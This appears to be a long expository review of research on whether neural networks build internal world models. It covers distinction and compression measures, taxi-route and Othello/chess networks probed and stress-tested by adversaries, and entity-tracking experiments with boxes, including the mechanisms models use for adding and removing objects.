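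A corridor has five rooms, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. A walker starts in room 1 and steps left (L) or right (R), and stepping through an end wall is illegal. Rooms 2 and 3 both allow L and R, so they have the same legal next steps. The continuation LL distinguishes them because it is legal from room 3 but not from room 2. The only other continuation of up to three steps that is legal from room 3 but not from room 2 is LLR, which extends LL.

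The two measures compare such distinguishing continuations with the ones a model implies. A model accepts a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above some threshold, 1% in the main tests. For states q₁ and q₂, let D be the set of continuations that are legal from q₁ but not from q₂, and let B contain only the minimal ones, which stop at the first step that is illegal from q₂. Let D_m and B_m be the same sets according to the model, after one history that leads to q₁ and another that leads to q₂. Then

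$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B \cap D_m|}{|B|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|B_m \cap D|}{|B_m|}$$

The distinction measure consists of recall and precision, computed for pairs of different states. Recall is the share of real differences that the model finds, and precision is the share of the differences it finds that are real. The compression measure uses two histories that end in the same state, so there is no real difference to find. The model scores 1 if it treats each continuation the same way after both histories, and 0 if it accepts even one after the first history but not after the second.

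In the corridor, the history RR ends in room 3 and the history R ends in room 2. LL is legal only from room 3, so a model that accepts LL after both histories fails to distinguish the rooms, and its recall is 0. Another model might accept LL and RL after RR and reject both after R. Its recall is 1 because it distinguishes the rooms by LL, but its precision is only ½ because RL is legal from both rooms. The compression test can compare RR with RRRL, which also ends in room 3. A model that accepts the continuation RR after one of these histories and rejects it after the other scores 0 for the pair, even if it treats all other continuations the same.

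### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues generated routes between the start and end points of real Manhattan taxi rides, using a map with 4,580 intersections. Each training sequence gave the origin, the destination and a list of compass directions. They trained one transformer on shortest routes, a second on shortest routes under simulated traffic, and a third on random walks.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Location decoded by probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
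|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, varied traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The first model also found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of origin and destination. To see whether its poor scores on the new measures matter, Vafa and colleagues added detours by replacing some of the model's turns with random legal ones. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%, and with a 10% chance it fell to 8%. The model trained on random walks still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half of its turns were detours.

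Detours are directly relevant to counterfactual depth because the model would not have chosen them. The shortest-route model could continue correctly after its own turns, but it quickly failed after other legal turns.

The researchers also drew the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes, adding a false street only when a route did not fit the real map. The resulting map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that would have to pass over others. As a control, they inserted random errors into correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to Manhattan, so the model's errors were not just isolated mistakes.

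The scores depend heavily on the probability threshold. At a threshold of 10%, the random-walk model's compression score falls from about 0.5 to 0.16. At one in a million, it rises to 0.99, but distinction recall drops to 0.11. At one in 10,000, the model scores 0.79 for compression, 1.00 for distinction precision and 0.97 for distinction recall. These scores look much closer to those of a correct map than the scores in the main table do.

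Compression can also penalise a model for good predictions. In the simulated traffic, a driver's earlier turns are evidence about which streets are slow, so a good predictor might expect different turns from two drivers at the same corner with the same destination. This would not explain a low score for the random-walk model, because earlier turns in a random walk carry no information about which streets are slow.

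### Othello games and seating puzzles

Vafa and colleagues then tested the two Othello networks that Li and colleagues had trained. The network trained on random games did very well, scoring 0.98 for compression, 0.99 for distinction precision and 1.00 for recall. Even when the researchers replaced half of its moves with other legal ones, at least 97% of its games stayed legal. For this network, the results of the output tests agree with those of the probes and activation edits.

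The network trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27. These scores may partly reflect what it was trained to predict. Good players avoid many legal moves, so a network that imitates them should give those moves a low probability, which reduces recall. The order of moves may also reveal something about the players, as it did for Karvonen's chess network, which would justify different predictions on the same board. Neither point explains the detour results, which count only illegal moves. Replacing 1% of the network's moves reduced the share of legal games from 100% to 66%, and replacing 10% reduced it to 5%.

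The same paper tested eight general-purpose models on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. The state is the set of seating arrangements that the statements so far leave possible. The compression test measures whether a model judges a further statement the same way after two different lists of statements that leave the same arrangements possible. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution but scored 0.21 on compression. Scores across the eight models ranged from 0.08 to 0.53, even though the models could reason in writing. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to current models. The puzzles also test consistency more than the effects of actions, because a new statement changes what the reader knows about the seating, not the seating itself.

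### What a network falls back on when it learns a new task

Two networks that make the same predictions may still generalise differently when they learn something new. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) use this difference to investigate what a network has learned. They train it further on a few examples of a new task and see how it generalises to other cases. The tendency to extend limited data in one way rather than another is called inductive bias.

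Their main example is planetary motion. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on a planet. If the network had organised its knowledge around Newton's mechanics, a few examples should have been enough, because force depends in a simple way on masses and distance:

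$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

The predicted forces were inaccurate. Vafa and colleagues then used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits given data, to find the law implied by the predictions. It returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's law. In one formula, the force depended on the cosine of a cosine of a mass. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the right law in all five samples.

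This test is harder than it looks because the force depends on the planet's mass, which has almost no effect on its orbit around a heavy sun. The mass therefore can't be inferred from positions alone. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by including two correct force values from each test orbit in the further training. They also tried systems of two bodies with comparable masses, and the formula was still wrong. The results are good evidence that a model can predict motion accurately without learning a reusable law of force, but predicting a planet's next position doesn't require representing force at all.

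In a smaller experiment, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were given the positions of a planet and ten values of the force, without being told what the values measured. Most of their predictions of the force at the remaining points were poor. Newton's law was certainly in their training data, so the failure was in recognising that it applied. The experiment covered only five solar systems, and all three models are now old.

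For Othello, the researchers gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the network on 100 labelled games. A network that relies on the board should predict the same label for two sequences of moves that reach the same board. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels and computed two scores, one for treating identical boards alike and one for telling different boards apart, with 1 as the best value. A transformer already trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 and 0.62. One without that earlier training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves did not improve either score.

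The trained networks tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. The transformer's score for telling boards apart was 0.46 when the boards had the same legal moves and 0.63 when they had different ones. Networks trained to output the whole board often got squares wrong, but the boards they produced still implied exactly the right legal moves. One would expect this if next-move training rewards a network only for tracking the parts of the board that affect the next move.

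There is other evidence that the transformer represents the board. In the same study, the trained transformer learned to predict which colour had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for an untrained one, and Nanda and colleagues used a linear probe to read whole boards from a similar network. A network's activations can contain the board alongside the list of moves and much else, so further training on only 100 examples may make the network rely on something other than the board.

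### Soundness and adversaries in chess

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, avoid the probability threshold by testing soundness. If W(s) is the set of legal continuations of a sequence s, and m(s) is the continuation the model actually produces, the model is sound if

$$m(s) \in W(s) \quad \text{for every legal } s \text{ with } W(s) \neq \varnothing$$

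A single counterexample is enough to show that a model is unsound. A model can be sound without considering every legal move, which matters for networks trained on good players because they may play only strong moves. Balogh and Jelasity add that a model cannot, in general, learn exactly the right set of sequences from examples alone, even for simple languages, but that it can in theory learn to produce only legal ones under reasonable assumptions.

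The researchers trained 24 chess networks, each with 86 million weights, using six collections of games and four training methods. Three collections contained random games, and the other three contained games by people or chess programs. Two of the methods were ordinary next-token prediction and predicting all legal moves. The other two combined each of these with a board probe trained together with the network. On new games, between 94.65% and 99.98% of the networks' moves were legal.

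Each network then played Black against an adversary that made only legal moves. The adversary succeeded if the network made an illegal move or wrongly declared the game over. The strongest adversary checked the probabilities the network would give to its replies after each legal White move, and chose the move that made some illegal reply most probable. Another chose the move that caused the largest error in the board decoded by a probe, and a third, adapted from the taxi experiment, chose the move to which the network gave the lowest probability. For comparison, White also played at random or played the legal move to which the network gave the highest probability.

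The table shows how often each way of playing White succeeded against two networks trained on next-token prediction. Their legal-move rates were 99.86% (random games) and 99.85% (human games). Each test started from 1,000 openings. The ordinary openings were ten moves long and came from the training data.

| How White plays | 10 million random games | 16 million human games, ordinary openings | 16 million human games, 60 random opening moves |
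|---|---|---|---|
| Network's favourite legal move | 17.2% | 28.7% | 35.1% |
| Random legal move | 67.3% | 10.7% | 49.5% |
| Move the network least expects | 51.6% | about 7% | 37.4% |
| Move that most misleads the probe | 54.1% | about 6% | 24.5% |
| Move that makes an illegal reply most likely | 97.2% | about 38% | 86.4% |

None of the 24 networks was sound, and the strongest adversary succeeded nearly every time against most of them. Networks with high legal-move rates can still fail this way, partly because small error rates add up over many moves. A network with a legal-move rate of 99.85% makes about one illegal move in every 670, or one in every nine or ten human games of average length. An adversary can steer the game towards these errors instead of waiting for them.

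The network trained on human games looked much more robust until the games opened with thirty random moves by each player. Such openings lead to positions far from anything in the training data, although the rules stay the same. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that such networks favour moves that lead back to familiar positions, where they rarely make mistakes. If the network had learned a general transition function for chess, the random openings should have made little difference.

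Some of the adversaries' successes are weaker evidence against a world model than they seem. Against the network trained on 10 million random games, about half of the strongest adversary's successes came from the network declaring the game over too early. Many networks, especially those trained to predict all legal moves, also failed suddenly once a game passed 150 moves, the maximum in the training data. Beyond that length even harmless opponents beat them, so a success rate near 100% partly reflects the unfamiliar length. This failure is still informative, because the legal moves on a chess board do not depend on whether the network has seen a game that long.

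Some illegal moves are stronger evidence of a wrong board state than others. Moving a piece from an empty square, or moving an opponent's piece, clearly suggests that the network has recorded the position incorrectly. More common errors were choosing a piece that could not move and breaking more complicated rules, such as those on castling or jumping over pieces. A network might make these mistakes even with every piece recorded in the right place.

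### Whether the decoded board drives the next move

Balogh and Jelasity also conclude that in most of their networks the board decoded by a probe has no causal role in choosing the next move. The adversary that misled the probe increased the probe's errors, but it was weak at provoking illegal moves and sometimes did worse than letting the network choose White's moves. Training a probe together with the network raised the probe's accuracy to almost 100% on the larger collections of games, yet the network became hardly any sounder. The decoded board also ruled out 81% of the illegal moves that the probe-directed adversary provoked from the network trained on human games.

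Their last piece of evidence uses gradients. The gradient of an error is the direction in which changing an activation increases the error fastest. If predicting the move and decoding the board relied on the same features, one might expect their gradients to point in similar directions. In all 24 networks they were almost perpendicular. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two arbitrary directions in a 768-dimensional space are usually nearly perpendicular anyway. The probe's gradient also depends mostly on squares the probe is unsure about, which may have little to do with the next move.

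These findings seem to contradict the experiments in which editing a network's internal board changed its moves, but the tests differ. Balogh and Jelasity did not edit the internal board, and they decoded it only from the last layer, where edits had no effect in the eight-layer Othello network of Hazineh and colleagues. The networks also differed in their training data and in how they split moves into tokens.

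The most likely way to reconcile these results is the explanation Hazineh and colleagues proposed for Othello: the network uses its representation of the board in the middle layers, and the last layer holds an unused copy. Balogh and Jelasity's evidence would then apply only to that copy. Editing the middle layers of the same 24 networks would test this.

### Training networks to report the whole position

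Legal moves are only indirect evidence about the state, so Walker and Lyons (2026), in *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, train networks to output the state itself. After each move in a list, the network must give 75 labels, 64 for the contents of the squares and 11 for whose turn it is, castling rights, possible en passant captures and two move counters. A position counts as correct only if all 75 labels are right. This measures how well a type of network can learn to track state when it is trained on the right answers, but not whether the same ability arises from predicting text.

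Walker and Lyons compared a transformer with three recurrent networks, SLiCE, Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet. A recurrent network keeps a memory of fixed size and updates it after each move, much as a transition function turns one state into the next, while a transformer can look back at the whole list of moves. All the networks learned from about 10 million human games. Walker and Lyons tested them on new human games, random games, and random games cut to the same lengths as the human ones. The table gives the percentage of positions with all 75 labels correct for networks of two sizes.

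| Network | Size (weights) | Human games | Random games, human length | Random games, full length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | about 8 million | 74.4% | 39.1% | 8.6% |
| SLiCE | about 8 million | 96.6% | 74.7% | 33.2% |
| Mamba-3 | about 9 million | 98.1% | 81.6% | 33.3% |
| Gated DeltaNet | about 8 million | 99.1% | 88.4% | 36.2% |
| Transformer | about 37 million | 99.96% | 97.4% | 72.9% |
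| SLiCE | about 38 million | 99.95% | 96.6% | 73.5% |
| Mamba-3 | about 43 million | 99.99% | 99.0% | 81.1% |
| Gated DeltaNet | about 35 million | 99.96% | 98.7% | 61.2% |

At the smaller size, the recurrent networks do much better than the transformer on every test. At the larger size, all the networks perform about equally well on human games, and the transformer does better than SLiCE on random games of human length and better than Gated DeltaNet on full-length random games. A larger transformer can therefore make up for much of the disadvantage, which the mathematical limits on transformers help explain.

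Every move in the random test, described by its start and end squares, also occurs in the training data, so the drop from human to random games can't come from unfamiliar moves. All four of the larger networks were still right at least 99.9% of the time on positions that never appeared in training, so memorised positions do not explain the success on human games either. What the networks learned transfers to new positions, but it transfers better to those that resemble human play.

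Length is a second difficulty in full-length random games, which average 328 moves, compared with 69 for human games. Some of the resulting errors are in the counters rather than the pieces. The larger Gated DeltaNet had the whole board right in 87% of these positions but both counters right in only 66%. The larger transformer had the board right in 81%. Small errors also accumulate over a game. On random games of human length, the same transformer got 97.4% of positions right, but it got every position right in only 76.6% of games.

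Requiring every label to be right treats a wrong move counter and a missing queen as equally bad. In *Tracking World States with Language Models*, Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025) propose instead comparing the legal moves in the position a language model reports with those in the true position. This measure takes account of how an error affects the available moves, and it doesn't require access to the model's activations. Using it, they found that language models have difficulty keeping a coherent position over long sequences of moves.

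Judging positions by the moves they allow makes sense if the purpose of tracking a state is to know what can happen next. But comparing only the next move can miss errors that matter later. The position with White's queen and rook exchanged and the wrong Othello boards whose legal moves happened to be right would all be scored as fully correct. Comparing longer continuations, as Vafa and colleagues do, would reveal the differences.

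### What standard is fair

People make mistakes in strange positions too. Chase and Simon found that expert chess players rely heavily on recognising familiar configurations and do not simply search further ahead, according to the survey of chess research in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026). Experts' accuracy might therefore also fall after 60 random moves, but we would not conclude from this that they have no idea of the board.

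These networks receive only a list of moves, so they should be compared with a person playing blindfold chess rather than one who can see the board. That person's opponent would also have to know how inclined they were to make each illegal move, and choose moves to exploit this. Any human player would probably make some illegal moves under these conditions. Vafa and colleagues, Balogh and Jelasity, and Walker and Lyons did not test people on the same tasks, so there are no human scores for comparison.

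Soundness is too strict a test of whether a system represents states at all, because one error in a million positions fails it, though it is a reasonable requirement for software that has to obey rules without supervision. The size and pattern of the errors are more informative. Rare errors scattered over all kinds of positions would suggest an almost correct transition function. The errors described here become much more frequent after detours and random openings and at unusual lengths, which suggests that the networks' knowledge of what actions do is tied to the situations in which those actions usually occur.

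The Othello network trained on random games is an important exception. It performed almost perfectly after detours because its training data already included every kind of legal move. The taxi model trained on random walks also handled detours much better than the models trained on sensible routes. Ordinary text is more like the sensible routes than the random walks in this respect.

A person who loses track of a game can also write the position down after each move and work from the notes, which most of these small networks cannot do. General-purpose language models can do it through written reasoning, so their failures on a long list of moves may depend as much on how they were asked to answer as on what they can track.

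## Tracking objects through a text

Most of the networks in the board-game experiments learned only from game records. Models trained on ordinary text face a looser version of the same problem, called entity tracking. It means following how things move and change through a text, including changes that no sentence states. If a box in a story holds only a key and someone takes the key out, the reader should conclude that the box is empty.

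### Beakers and doors

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, asked whether language models work well only because they capture which words tend to occur together. A year before Othello-GPT, they looked for representations of objects' states inside two transformers, T5 and BART. Each text in one of their datasets, Alchemy, describes seven beakers of coloured liquid and then gives instructions to pour, mix or drain them. For example, if the first beaker holds one unit of green liquid and the third holds three units of red, pouring the third into the first and mixing leaves four units of brown in the first and none in the third. The other texts came from TextWorld, a program that generates text adventures in which a player takes actions such as opening a wooden door.

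Probes classified 75–76% of the beaker states correctly, but *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023) reanalysed the results and found that almost all the correct answers were on easy cases. Each instruction affects at most two of the seven beakers, so 62.7% of the tested beakers still had their original contents. Many of the others had become empty, which can be inferred from the word "drain" without knowing what was in the beaker before. These two kinds of cases made up 87.6% of the data. The probe was right on 86.8% of them and on only 3.1% of the rest. In TextWorld, the probe scored 96.9%, but a baseline that ignored the story and gave the most common answer scored 88.5%.

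Li, Nye and Andreas had also edited activations. They ran a model on a description followed by an instruction that changed one beaker, then ran it again with an instruction that drained a different beaker. They copied the second run's activations for the drained beaker into the first run, and the model's next instruction became much more likely to fit both changes. The copied activations came from the beaker's original description, so they included information from later in the text. This is possible in T5 because it processes its input in both directions, whereas GPT and Llama models process theirs only from left to right. Kim and Schuster objected that every copied beaker was empty. The edit therefore shows that "drain" changes the activations at a beaker's description, but not that those activations would record specific contents, such as four units of brown liquid.

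T5 and BART may have tracked the beakers despite the low score on the hard cases. The first linear probes on Othello-GPT also failed, because they used the wrong labels. Kim and Schuster left the question open and designed a test of models' answers.

### The box task

The test describes seven boxes and their contents, then lists operations that put objects in, take them out or move them between boxes. The model has to complete a sentence about the contents of one box. In one item, Box 0 starts with a painting, Box 1 with a bell, Box 2 with a guitar, Box 3 with an egg, a mirror and a sheet, Box 4 with a chemical, Box 5 with a disk and a wire, and Box 6 with a glass and a knife. After five operations, the model has to say what Box 6 contains.

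| Operation | Box 6 afterwards |
|---|---|
| Move the glass from Box 6 to Box 4 | knife |
| Put the gift into Box 5 | knife |
| Move the guitar from Box 2 to Box 6 | knife, guitar |
| Put the milk into Box 4 | knife, guitar |
| Remove the mirror and the sheet from Box 3 | knife, guitar |

Several shortcuts give wrong answers here. Repeating the opening description gives the glass and the knife. Listing everything the text mentions with Box 6 gives the glass, the knife and the guitar. Using only the last sentence about Box 6 gives the guitar alone. The model gets credit only if it names every object in the box and no others.

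Kim and Schuster designed the whole dataset to block other shortcuts. They assigned 100 everyday objects to boxes at random, so a model can't rely on having learned that eggs often end up in bowls. No operation empties a box outright, so no single word reveals the answer as "drain" did. In some versions, the worked examples in the prompt share almost no words with the test items, to rule out copying a pattern of phrases. No test item starts with the same number of objects in each box as a training item, so a model can't reuse a training answer with new names.

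Each scenario has 12 operations, and the test asks about every box at the start and after each operation, which makes 91 questions. Many are still easy, such as those about Boxes 0 and 1 in the item above, which never change, so the model can answer by copying the opening description. Kim and Schuster therefore grouped their accuracy results by how many operations had affected the box in question. They compared these results with a baseline that picks up to three objects at random from those mentioned in the same clauses as the box.

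OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's Flan-T5 mostly repeated the opening description, so they were accurate on unchanged boxes and almost always wrong on changed ones. The GPT-3.5 models did better, and one of them, text-davinci-003, still gave a box's exact contents in more than a quarter of cases after seven changes to it. GPT-4 was considerably better, but its accuracy also fell as the changes accumulated.

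Two harder versions of the task require the model to infer which objects an instruction refers to. One includes instructions to move "the contents" of a box without naming them. The other drops adjectives, so the model must know which guitar was in a box to identify "the guitar" as the blue one. On these versions, the accuracy of text-davinci-003 fell quickly towards the random baseline as the number of operations increased. After training on thousands of box items, T5 was almost perfect on the ordinary version. On the harder ones, it made nearly all of its mistakes on the operations that depend on context.

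### The effect of training on code

GPT-3.5 differed from GPT-3 in several ways, including training on a large amount of computer code. To isolate the effect of code, *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) compared open models with versions trained further on code. The table gives the percentage of boxes for which each model gave exactly the right contents.

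| Model | No change | 1 change | 2 changes | 3 changes | 5 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | 41 | 18 | 13 | 12 | 9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 72 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 97 | 58 | 34 | 24 | 18 |
| Llama 2 13B | 77 | 25 | 16 | 13 | 8 |
| Code Llama 13B | 96 | 61 | 33 | 25 | 22 |
| Llama 2 70B | 99 | 72 | 44 | 31 | 25 |
| Code Llama 70B | 99 | 77 | 54 | 47 | 37 |

The older Llama 7B most clearly shows why the "no change" column needs to be separate. It was right on 98% of unchanged boxes but on fewer than 1% of boxes with one change.

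Training on code helped most of the models in the table a great deal, but it did little for the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 or Google's Gemma. Kim and colleagues suggest that predicting code rewards a model for tracking the values of variables, which change from line to line much as the contents of boxes do. Their comparison can't fully separate the effect of code from that of extra training, since Code Llama was trained on 500 billion more tokens than Llama 2. They found no consistent benefit from further training on mathematics, but some of the mathematical data sets were far smaller than the code ones.

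### Later models and ordinary stories

Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, does much better. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a reworded version of the box task. When the prompt included two worked examples and asked for a list of all the boxes, the model was right in 91.5% of cases after one change, 74.3% after three and 55.3% after seven. With no examples and only an unfinished sentence to continue, it scored 28.8% after one change. A low score on this task can therefore result from the prompt as well as from a failure to track objects.

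Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) argue in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* that the box task is too much like running a program. They wrote short stories in which somebody tidies a room and moves up to four objects between a bag, a box, a basket and a drawer, and gave the same kind of stories to 48 people. On open questions about where an object was, people's accuracy fell from 87.2% in the simplest stories to 65.0% in the hardest ones they read. The fall depended on the number of things to follow, not on how recently the object had appeared.

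For the smaller models, Drożdż and Heilbron compared the probabilities of two continuations, in which the character picks up the object from either the right place or a wrong one. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Among the Pythia models, which learned mainly from ordinary text, accuracy rose from 53.5% with 70 million weights to 89.6% with 12 billion, and reached the human level of about 79% at 410 million. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B were close to perfect at every level of difficulty. Replacing the objects with invented words such as "pothlard", or with implausible objects such as a volcano, changed accuracy by no more than three percentage points, so the models were not relying on where keys and books usually are.

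These results weaken the claim that tracking requires a large model trained on a lot of code, though Pythia's training data did include some code. But the stories are also easier than the box task for a reason that has little to do with natural language. The story questions are about where an object is, and in the example stories the last sentence that names the object also gives its final place, so a reader can answer from that sentence alone. The box task requires listing what a box contains, so a reader has to combine several sentences and leave out objects that have been removed.

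The comparison with people also needs care, because participants had 40 seconds to read a story and then answered from memory, while a transformer has access to every word as it answers. Kim and Schuster argue that a fair comparison would let people reread the description, and report that they had no trouble with the box task themselves when they could reread it.

### How a model finds what is in a box

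Correct answers don't show how a model reaches them. Most research on this starts with a simpler problem, called binding, in which nothing changes. The text lists which object is in each box, for example an apple in Box F, a computer in Box Q and a document in Box X, and the model then has to say what Box F contains.

Tang and colleagues summarise the main findings. Feng and Steinhardt found in 2023 that a model gives each pair an order ID, a signal in the activations that marks its place in the list, such as first or second. In 2024 Prakash and colleagues identified the components that pass this signal along. They are attention heads, the parts of a layer that select which earlier tokens to take information from. The heads work in four steps:

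1. At a box's label in the list, heads in early layers read the phrase around it and record the order ID.
2. When the label appears again in the question, heads in the middle layers look back to its first appearance and copy the order ID.
3. At the last word of the question, other heads collect the order ID from the label.
4. Heads in later layers use it to find the object at that place in the list and raise the probability of its name.

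*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists 40 heads that carry out the last step in the original Llama 7B. In 2025, Prakash and colleagues described this kind of retrieval more generally as a "lookback". That same year, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that position is one of at least three signals models use to bind things together, and that the mix of signals varies with the text. Position works best near the beginning and end of a list, and it is imprecise, so neighbouring objects also become somewhat more likely.

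Binding alone lets a model retrieve where an object was first placed, but not what has happened to it since. A model with only this mechanism would repeat the opening description, as GPT-3 and Flan-T5 did.

### When the contents come together

Tang and colleagues extended this work to texts in which the contents of the boxes change. They studied Gemma 2 2B, Code Llama 13B and Llama 3.1 70B, and first asked when a model works out what is in the boxes. It might update a record of all seven boxes as it reads, or it might wait until the question names a box and then collect the relevant facts from earlier in the text.

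To find out, they trained linear probes on the activations at the last word before the answer. For each of the 100 objects, a whole-world probe had to predict which box the object was in, or that it was absent. A queried-box probe only had to predict whether the object was in the box named in the question. In the item above, the correct output for the bell is "Box 1" from the whole-world probe and "no" from the queried-box probe, because the question is about Box 6.

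In Code Llama 13B, the whole-world probes stayed below 0.3 accuracy at every layer on objects mentioned in the text, compared with about 0.12 for random guessing. The queried-box probes reached nearly 0.9, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Other probes could easily detect which objects the text had mentioned, so the activation contained some information about the rest of the room, but the whole-world probes could not reliably recover which box held each object. Results for Llama 3.1 70B were similar.

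The figure of 0.9 is less impressive than it looks. In the item above, only two of the 13 objects end up in Box 6, so a probe that always predicted "no" would be right about 11 of them, or 85%. Recall and precision are more informative. The queried-box probes found 63% of the objects that were in the box (recall), and 57% of the objects they assigned to the box were there (precision). The low score for the whole world is harder to dismiss, because many objects never leave the box they start in, so even a copy of the opening description should have allowed a higher score.

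The model might still store the state in pieces, with each box's contents at the last sentence about that box. Tang and colleagues also tested this by training probes at the box numbers inside the operations. In Code Llama, these probes found only 29% of the objects in the box, and 13% of the objects they assigned to it were correct. This check is weaker than the main one because it covered only the final layer, and in Othello networks, edits to the internal board state had an effect in the middle layers but not in the last ones.

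Next, they tested whether the model goes through the changes in order once it has the question. Box 6 held the glass and the knife, then only the knife, then the knife and the guitar. If the model worked through this history layer by layer, probes for the earlier contents should do best in earlier layers, and probes for the final contents in later ones. Instead, both did best at about the same layers. The probes for earlier contents were less accurate, as expected if they were detecting objects that the earlier and final states share. The model seems to combine all the relevant operations at once. By contrast, Li, Guo and Andreas had found step-by-step composition across layers in models trained specifically to track permutations.

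The contrast with Othello-GPT is partly due to differences between the tasks. Almost any square on an Othello board can affect which moves are legal next, so computing the whole board after every move helps a network predict moves. Completing a text about seven boxes usually requires the contents of only one box at a time. The box operations also name the objects they affect, whereas a record of an Othello game doesn't list the discs that each move turns over. Tang and colleagues suspect that naming the objects makes keeping a running state less useful for a model.

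### Adding an object and removing one

Code Llama uses nearly the same method for an operation that puts an object into a box as it does for the opening list. Tang and colleagues identified the heads involved by path patching, which meant running the model on two texts with different objects, replacing one head's output in the first run with its output from the second, and measuring how the probability of the right object changed. The later groups of heads overlapped considerably between the operation and the list. The earlier groups shared few heads, but those that record the position had the same function in both.

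A further experiment shows that these heads pass on the positions of objects in the text's lists. Text A has the apple in Box 1 and the jade in Box 2, adds the map to Box 3 and the photo to Box 1, and asks about Box 1. The right answers are the apple, which is first in the opening list, and the photo, which is second among the additions. In text B, the right answers are the orange, which is second in the opening list, and the pear, which is first among the additions. When the researchers copied the activation at the last word of text B into text A at the middle layers, the model's answers shifted towards the jade and the map. The activation contained the positions "second" and "first", which the model applied to the lists in text A. Copying the activation at later layers shifted the answers to the orange and the pear, because by then it contained the names.

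Removing an object can't work this way, because the model has to leave something out. Tang and colleagues compared texts with and without a sentence that removes the apple. The sentence raised the model's scores for most objects in the text, but it raised the apple's score less, so the apple fell in the ranking. The apple also fell, but less, when the sentence removed it from a box other than the one in the question.

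The researchers then trained probes to classify whether each object had never been in a given box, was in it, or had been removed from it. In a sentence about removing an apple from Box 0, the probes could detect the removal both at the word "apple" and at the number 0. To test which of these two signals the model uses, the researchers erased each one from the activations. Erasing the signal at "apple", in one of the early layers, often made Code Llama name the apple again as if nobody had removed it. Erasing it at the box number had no effect.

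The model therefore attaches a "removed" tag to the apple and largely ignores which box it came from. The signal at the object stays steady as more operations follow, while the signal at the box number weakens, even though the latter would be a better basis for an answer because the model has read both the object and the box by that point. The model handles a move like a removal and an addition in one sentence, putting a "removed" tag on the object and a "present" tag at the number of its new box.

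This crude method works in the original box task. Removing an object from the whole world gives the same answer there as removing it from one box, because each object exists only once, the operations are always possible, and nothing that leaves the room comes back.

### Failures that follow from the tag

Because the researchers knew how the model handled removal, they could predict where it would fail. They wrote 300 items for each of three situations that the original task leaves out. The table shows how often the models wrongly omitted the object from their answers, and how often erasing the tag in the best single layer restored it in those cases.

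| Situation | Wrongly dropped, Code Llama 13B | Wrongly dropped, Llama 3.1 70B | Repaired, 13B | Repaired, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Box 0 and Box 3 each hold a pill. Remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

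The item with two pills is the best test because a careful reader would not conclude that taking a pill from one box empties another. Code Llama still left out the second pill more than half the time. The item with the hat is a weaker test because its instruction makes no sense, and a careful reader might decide that the writer had confused the boxes and that the hat is gone.

Llama 3.1 70B almost never lost track of the peach that came back, so it must have some way of letting a later operation override an earlier one. Erasing the tag repaired 50% of its failures, but that figure means little because it failed on only a handful of the 300 items. In Code Llama, erasing the tag repaired only a quarter of these failures. Tang and colleagues explain that the model also has to put the two operations in the right order, which erasing a tag can't do. The repairs confirm that the tag causes many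 of the failures, but erasing it isn't a practical fix, because someone has to know where the tag is and that it is wrong.

To predict the effect of an action rather than react to the words that describe it, a model must use both the state and the action, as in a transition function T(s, a). Removing the hat from Box 0 changes the state only if the hat is there. Code Llama mostly gives the same result whether or not it is, so its answer depends on the action but very little on the state. The original box task can't reveal this because every removal in it succeeds. Driving directions were similarly weak evidence in the Manhattan experiments, where models trained on sensible routes failed after detours.

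The mechanism is only partly known. Tang and colleagues couldn't find the heads that read the "removed" tag, and they noted that worked examples in the prompt may change how a model does the task. The drop in rank for objects removed from other boxes also appeared in Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models, including some with no special training on code, so it is not specific to Code Llama. But all these models are older and much smaller than today's frontier models, and the 70-billion-weight model avoided many of the smaller one's mistakes. Larger models may use better versions of the same method or a different one.

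Current models also usually reason in writing before they answer. Tang and colleagues suggest that this helps because each written step covers only a short stretch of text, where the more precise tags are still strong. But the written steps can introduce errors. In one case from *LongProc* (2025), a benchmark of long step-by-step outputs, GPT-4o gave the wrong location for a bobby pin at step 28 and repeated the mistake in later steps.

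### Whether a state assembled on demand counts

A model can therefore answer correctly about a state that it worked out only when asked. Whether this counts as state tracking depends on what the tracking is used for.

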